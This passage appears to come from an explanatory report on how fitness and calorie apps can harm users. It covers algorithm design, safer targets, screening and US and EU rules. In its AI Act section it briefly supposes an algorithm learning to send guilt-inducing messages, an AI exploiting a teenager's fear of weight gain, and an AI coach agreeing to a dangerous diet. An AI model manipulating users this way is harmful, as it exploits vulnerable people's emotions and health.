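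Regular mixed comparisons could help an algorithm notice that a user has changed. Suppose Ruth averaged 6,600 steps on three days when she saw fitter people and 6,000 on three days when she saw less active ones. Her true averages then change to 6,200 and 6,500. If the algorithm now shows her only fitter people, its average for them will fall towards 6,200 but never below 6,000, so it will never switch. If it shows her less active people every fifth day, the averages after 20 days are:

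fitter: (3 × 6,600 + 16 × 6,200) ÷ 19 ≈ 6,263

less active: (3 × 6,000 + 4 × 6,500) ÷ 7 ≈ 6,286

The algorithm now switches. Real step counts vary so much from day to day that the correction would usually take far longer. The test days could also reduce Ruth's activity. If she really did walk 200 more steps on days when she saw fitter people, showing her less active people every fifth day would lower her average by 40 steps a day.

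The algorithms in the Step Heroes trial picked at random in only 1% of decisions after the first nine days. With one decision a day, that is about one random pick every 100 days, which is too few to correct a mistake in a three-week trial. (The Shapley bandit addresses a different problem, how to share out turns between teammates.)

### Safer targets

A calorie app can limit the daily shortfall instead of accepting any deadline. Ruth, whose estimated need is 1,900 kcal a day, asked to lose 10 kg in 30 days. If the app allows a shortfall of at most 500 kcal a day, the earliest deadline it can offer is:

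10 × 7,700 ÷ 500 = 154 days

Her target is then 1,400 kcal a day. The app also needs a rule about the goal weight. Neither rule stops someone from eating less than the target or moving to another app. Some people find warnings about low intake motivating, so it may be better to apply the limit without presenting it as a challenge.

Streak pauses address a different problem, which is that even very reliable people are likely to lose a long streak if a single miss resets the counter. Someone who logs their food on 98% of days, with misses falling at random, has only a 13% chance of logging 100 days in a row. If the counter allows one miss, the chance of keeping the streak for 100 days rises to 40%, and if it allows two, to 68%.

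Rest days can do the same for exercise, and they also remove a reason to run on an injured ankle. The closest evidence is on adaptive step goals, which can fall after a period of low activity. These goals helped people stay active in Adams and colleagues' trial, but the trial didn't show whether people felt better. Adams's rule lowers goals slowly, so an app that used it would still need a way for Ruth to report that she has flu.

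Letting users override a target helps when something relevant has changed that the app has no record of, such as a pregnancy or a new job. But in the Dutch study of step goals, the least active users seemed to do better when the algorithm chose their goals. An app could suggest a goal and let the user change it within a safe range. Caro and colleagues' planned trial of workout difficulty could test part of this idea.

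An app could also ask new users a few questions about their eating before it shows them a calorie target. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 users are at risk, and the questionnaire identifies 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. For every 1,000 users, it will flag 40 who are at risk and 95 who are not, and it will miss 10 who are at risk. Only about 30% of the people it flags will be at risk.

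If screening wrongly flags someone as having a possible eating disorder, hiding calorie totals and suggesting sources of support would do them little harm, but locking them out could send them to an app with no safeguards. Screening also depends on people recognising their symptoms and answering honestly. Another reason for AI coaches to screen users is that language models gave safer replies in tests when the user's description mentioned an eating disorder.

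### Changing what the algorithm learns

An algorithm that maximises steps has no reason to avoid making people feel guilty. A designer can give it one by adding mood to the reward:

reward = relative change in steps + w × change in mood

The weight w sets how much mood counts. Suppose a message that makes Ruth feel guilty raises her steps by 10% but lowers her mood by one point on a five-point scale, while a friendlier message raises her steps by 6% and leaves her mood unchanged. The rewards are 0.10 − w and 0.06, so the algorithm selects the friendlier message only if w is more than 0.04. Since Ruth usually walks 5,000 steps, this means treating a point of mood as worth more than 200 steps. The designer has to choose how many steps a point of mood is worth, because this can't be determined from data. A simpler rule would be to drop any message that lowers people's mood by more than a set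 amount, regardless of how much it increases their steps.

Researchers have tried parts of this. Zhu and colleagues based half the reward on motivation, but their trial didn't establish that personalisation raised motivation. The HeartSteps algorithm accounts for a prompt's delayed negative effects, but measures them only in lost steps. Including mood also means asking users about it, which burdens them. If upset users stop answering, the algorithm will learn mostly from people who feel fine.

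Limiting exploration conflicts with running regular mixed comparisons, which require experimenting. Designers can reconcile the two by removing harmful options before the algorithm starts and letting it experiment freely among the rest. For example, they can exclude messages that call users lazy without first testing how users react.

The minimum rate of exploration also needs to be chosen carefully. HeartSteps decided five times a day whether to send a suggestion, with at least a 10% chance of sending one each time. Someone who no longer benefited would therefore still receive a suggestion about every two days. A 2% minimum would reduce this to about one every ten days, but the algorithm would take longer to detect if suggestions started to help again.

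In a trial, staff could also review warning signs, such as several days of falling mood, a sharp drop in recorded food or a message about an injury, and then contact the person or turn a feature off. The workload is manageable if only a small share of people are flagged. If 2% of a group of 3,300 were flagged each week, staff would have 66 people to contact. But if staff intervene early, the trial will show less harm than the same app would cause without supervision. Researchers could deal with this by deciding in advance to count anyone for whom staff turned off a feature as harmed.

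### Would gentler feedback motivate people less?

Some people may need harsher feedback to become more active. The least active students in the Fitbit study gained the most from leaderboards, and competition produced the largest gains in the STEP UP trial. A person who feels bad about a low step count may go for a walk because of it. An app that removed every feature that could hurt users might also remove the ones that motivate these people.

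Feedback can be accurate without being punitive. "You walked 4,100 steps, about 900 fewer than on a usual weekday" gives Ruth at least as much information as a red cross does, without suggesting that she has failed. The ExploreFit results are consistent with this, as is Zahrt and colleagues' trial, in which low counts made people feel worse without making them walk more.

Neither study changed only the tone while keeping the facts the same. A better test would show everyone their true step count, then randomly assign people who miss a goal to see a red cross, a neutral sentence or nothing. It would need to measure both steps and mood, because the harsher version might improve one and worsen the other. Tone also has limits. If Ruth hoped to walk 10,000 steps and walked 4,100, the number may disappoint her however kindly the app presents it.

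### What app makers have changed

Some companies already offer versions of these remedies. Apple's watchOS 11, released in 2024, lets wearers pause their daily activity targets without losing an award streak and set different targets for different days of the week. Garmin lets wearers replace its automatic step goal with their own, Google lets users hide its AI features, and OpenAI lets parents turn off ChatGPT's health feature on teenagers' accounts.

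Users have to find and use all of these settings themselves, so the settings may do least for people who don't realise a feature is harming them. Usage figures can't show whether the settings work, because a person who pauses their rings may be injured, on holiday or about to give up. A company could test this by reminding a random half of its users that the pause exists, then comparing mood and activity between the two halves.

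### What US rules cover

The table summarises how the main US and EU rules would probably apply to three kinds of harm. Its entries are interpretations of the rules, not decisions by a court or regulator.

| Rules | Discouragement | Distress | Unsafe target |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy on general wellness products | No | No | Probably not, unless the app has a medical purpose |
| EU medical-device law | No | Only if the app has a medical purpose and the harm is serious | Only if the app has a medical purpose |
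| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | No | Only if it is severe and results from manipulation or exploitation | Only under the same conditions |
| Proposed EU Digital Fairness Act | Probably not | Possibly, if a feature encourages compulsive use | Probably not, unless the app misleads users |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. By law, these do not include software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (January 2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding, explains how the agency applies this exclusion and which low-risk products it chooses not to regulate.

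A product must be only for general wellness, which includes fitness, sleep and weight management, and it must be low risk. It is not low risk if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body or uses a technology that could endanger people without special controls, such as a laser. The test does not cover distress or discouragement, so a leaderboard that upsets users can still count as low risk.

One example in the FDA's guidance is software that records food for weight management and alerts the user to unhealthy eating. The FDA does not treat this as a device function. In another example, it accepts that exercise tracking carries risks "such as inaccuracy" but still considers the technology safe if the product makes no claims about disease. An ordinary weight-loss app with a dangerously low calorie target would therefore probably stay outside the device rules. The FDA also warns that a product's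 inclusion under the policy doesn't show that it is safe or effective.

An app is not a general wellness product if it claims to treat anorexia, monitors a disease or alerts people to one. The FDA can therefore regulate frightening false alerts about heart rhythm, but not a discouraging readiness score.

An app that screens for eating disorders could lose its exemption because it is screening for an illness. But the guidance lets wellness products suggest seeing a health professional when a reading is outside the usual range, as long as they don't name a disease or call the reading abnormal. A calorie app might be able to use similar wording.

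In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, about a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Warning Letter to Fitness Wearable Sponsor Signals Increased Agency Focus* (2025), the agency reasoned that the feature was not low risk even if it was only for wellness, because a wrong reading could delay treatment or lead someone to go without it. WHOOP publicly disagreed.

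The January 2026 guidance was more lenient. In one example, it treats a wrist-worn device that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure as low risk if the maker has validated the blood-pressure values. FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026) ended the case in June, after WHOOP changed the feature and its labelling. The agency said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the new version. The dispute covered the medical consequences of a wrong reading but not how readings made people feel.

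The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, has also acted against weight-loss companies. It reached a settlement with WW and its subsidiary Kurbo over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The legal issue was the companies' alleged collection of children's personal information without their parents' permission, not whether the app might harm children's relationship with food. The FTC also finalised an order against NextMed, which sold weight-loss programmes online, over deceptive advertising and unfair billing. Similar rules could apply to a fitness app that lied about its results, but not to one that truthfully told Ruth she was last.

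### What EU rules cover

Whether EU medical-device law applies to an app also depends on what the maker intends it to do. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease, and excludes software for lifestyle and wellbeing. An app that sets step goals for the general public is therefore not covered, while one that sets exercise targets to treat heart disease may be. Makers of medical devices have to control risks and report serious incidents, which include a serious decline in someone's health. A severe eating disorder could qualify, but a bad mood after a missed goal would not.

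The EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. In both cases, the ban applies only if the system aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

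The ban probably wouldn't cover an algorithm that learned to send Ruth guilt-inducing messages, because being pushed into an unwanted walk is not significant harm. There would be a much stronger case for applying it to a system that exploited a teenager's fear of gaining weight and led her to starve herself. An AI coach that simply agreed to a dangerous diet is harder to classify, because the harm could be just as serious but a bad answer isn't necessarily manipulation.

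According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission's guidelines on the ban list subliminal techniques that encourage healthy choices, such as giving up smoking, among those unlikely to cause significant harm. ICT&health's *First EU AI Act guidelines* concludes that most AI health and fitness apps will be allowed. But an app meant to improve health can still cause harm, as the case of the injured Strava runner shows. National authorities enforce the ban, and eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of annual global turnover.

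The proposed Digital Fairness Act comes closer to addressing the features that fitness-app users complain about. The European Commission published it on 11 November 2026, and it would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and member states still have to agree on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). It would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

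Article 17 of the proposal covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), the article names engagement streaks, autoplay, endless scrolling and some interactions with AI. Companies would mainly have to let users turn these features off. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the duty applies if a feature's makers designed it to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that effect. A food-logging streak would probably be covered, and a leaderboard might be, depending on how people use it.

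The proposal doesn't address discouragement well, because discouraged users tend to use an app less, not compulsively. A calorie target that is too low isn't an addictive feature either. The app might break other parts of the law if it misled users about the target, for example by claiming that a dietitian had checked it when it came from a simple formula. The rules on personalisation cover advertising and prices, so they would not stop an app from giving Ruth an unsuitable step goal.

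Two broader changes could matter for fitness apps. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision, so unfair pressure to keep using a free app could break the law even if the user never buys anything. They also note that vulnerability could arise from someone's personal circumstances. However, the wording in the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog article is strict and refers to a circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". An eating disorder might meet that description, but a discouraging month probably wouldn't.

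The technology think tank ITIF (2026) objects that the Commission cites no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that books and television can be engaging too. The objection is somewhat persuasive for fitness apps, which people may want to use often. But a feature can harm people without causing addiction, and a rule requiring an off switch would still let people who like the feature keep it.

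Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks the off switch puts too much of the burden on users. The Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it could disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among people who supported EU action in its consultation, 58% wanted such features to be opt-in. The default could matter a great deal for streaks, because someone who feels compelled to protect a 97-day run may be the least willing to switch the counter off.

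Children may get separate protection under the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that the term "addictive design" also appears in the operative part of the proposal. The Act's rules could be important for calorie counters and streaks, since many eating disorders begin in adolescence.
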